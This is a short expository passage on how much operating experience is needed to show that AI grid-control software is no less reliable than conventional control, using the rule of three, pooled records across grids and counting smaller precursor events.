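Infrastructure also has few serious failures to count. Suppose a grid under conventional control has one major outage in 20 years. By the rule of three, AI control software would need to run for 60 years without a major outage to show that it was no worse. Operators of twelve similar grids could accumulate those 60 years in five by pooling their records, provided they all ran the same version of the software throughout. Few suppliers leave software unchanged for that long, so operators would also have to count smaller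 events, such as voltage briefly leaving its normal range, and establish how often those lead to an outage.
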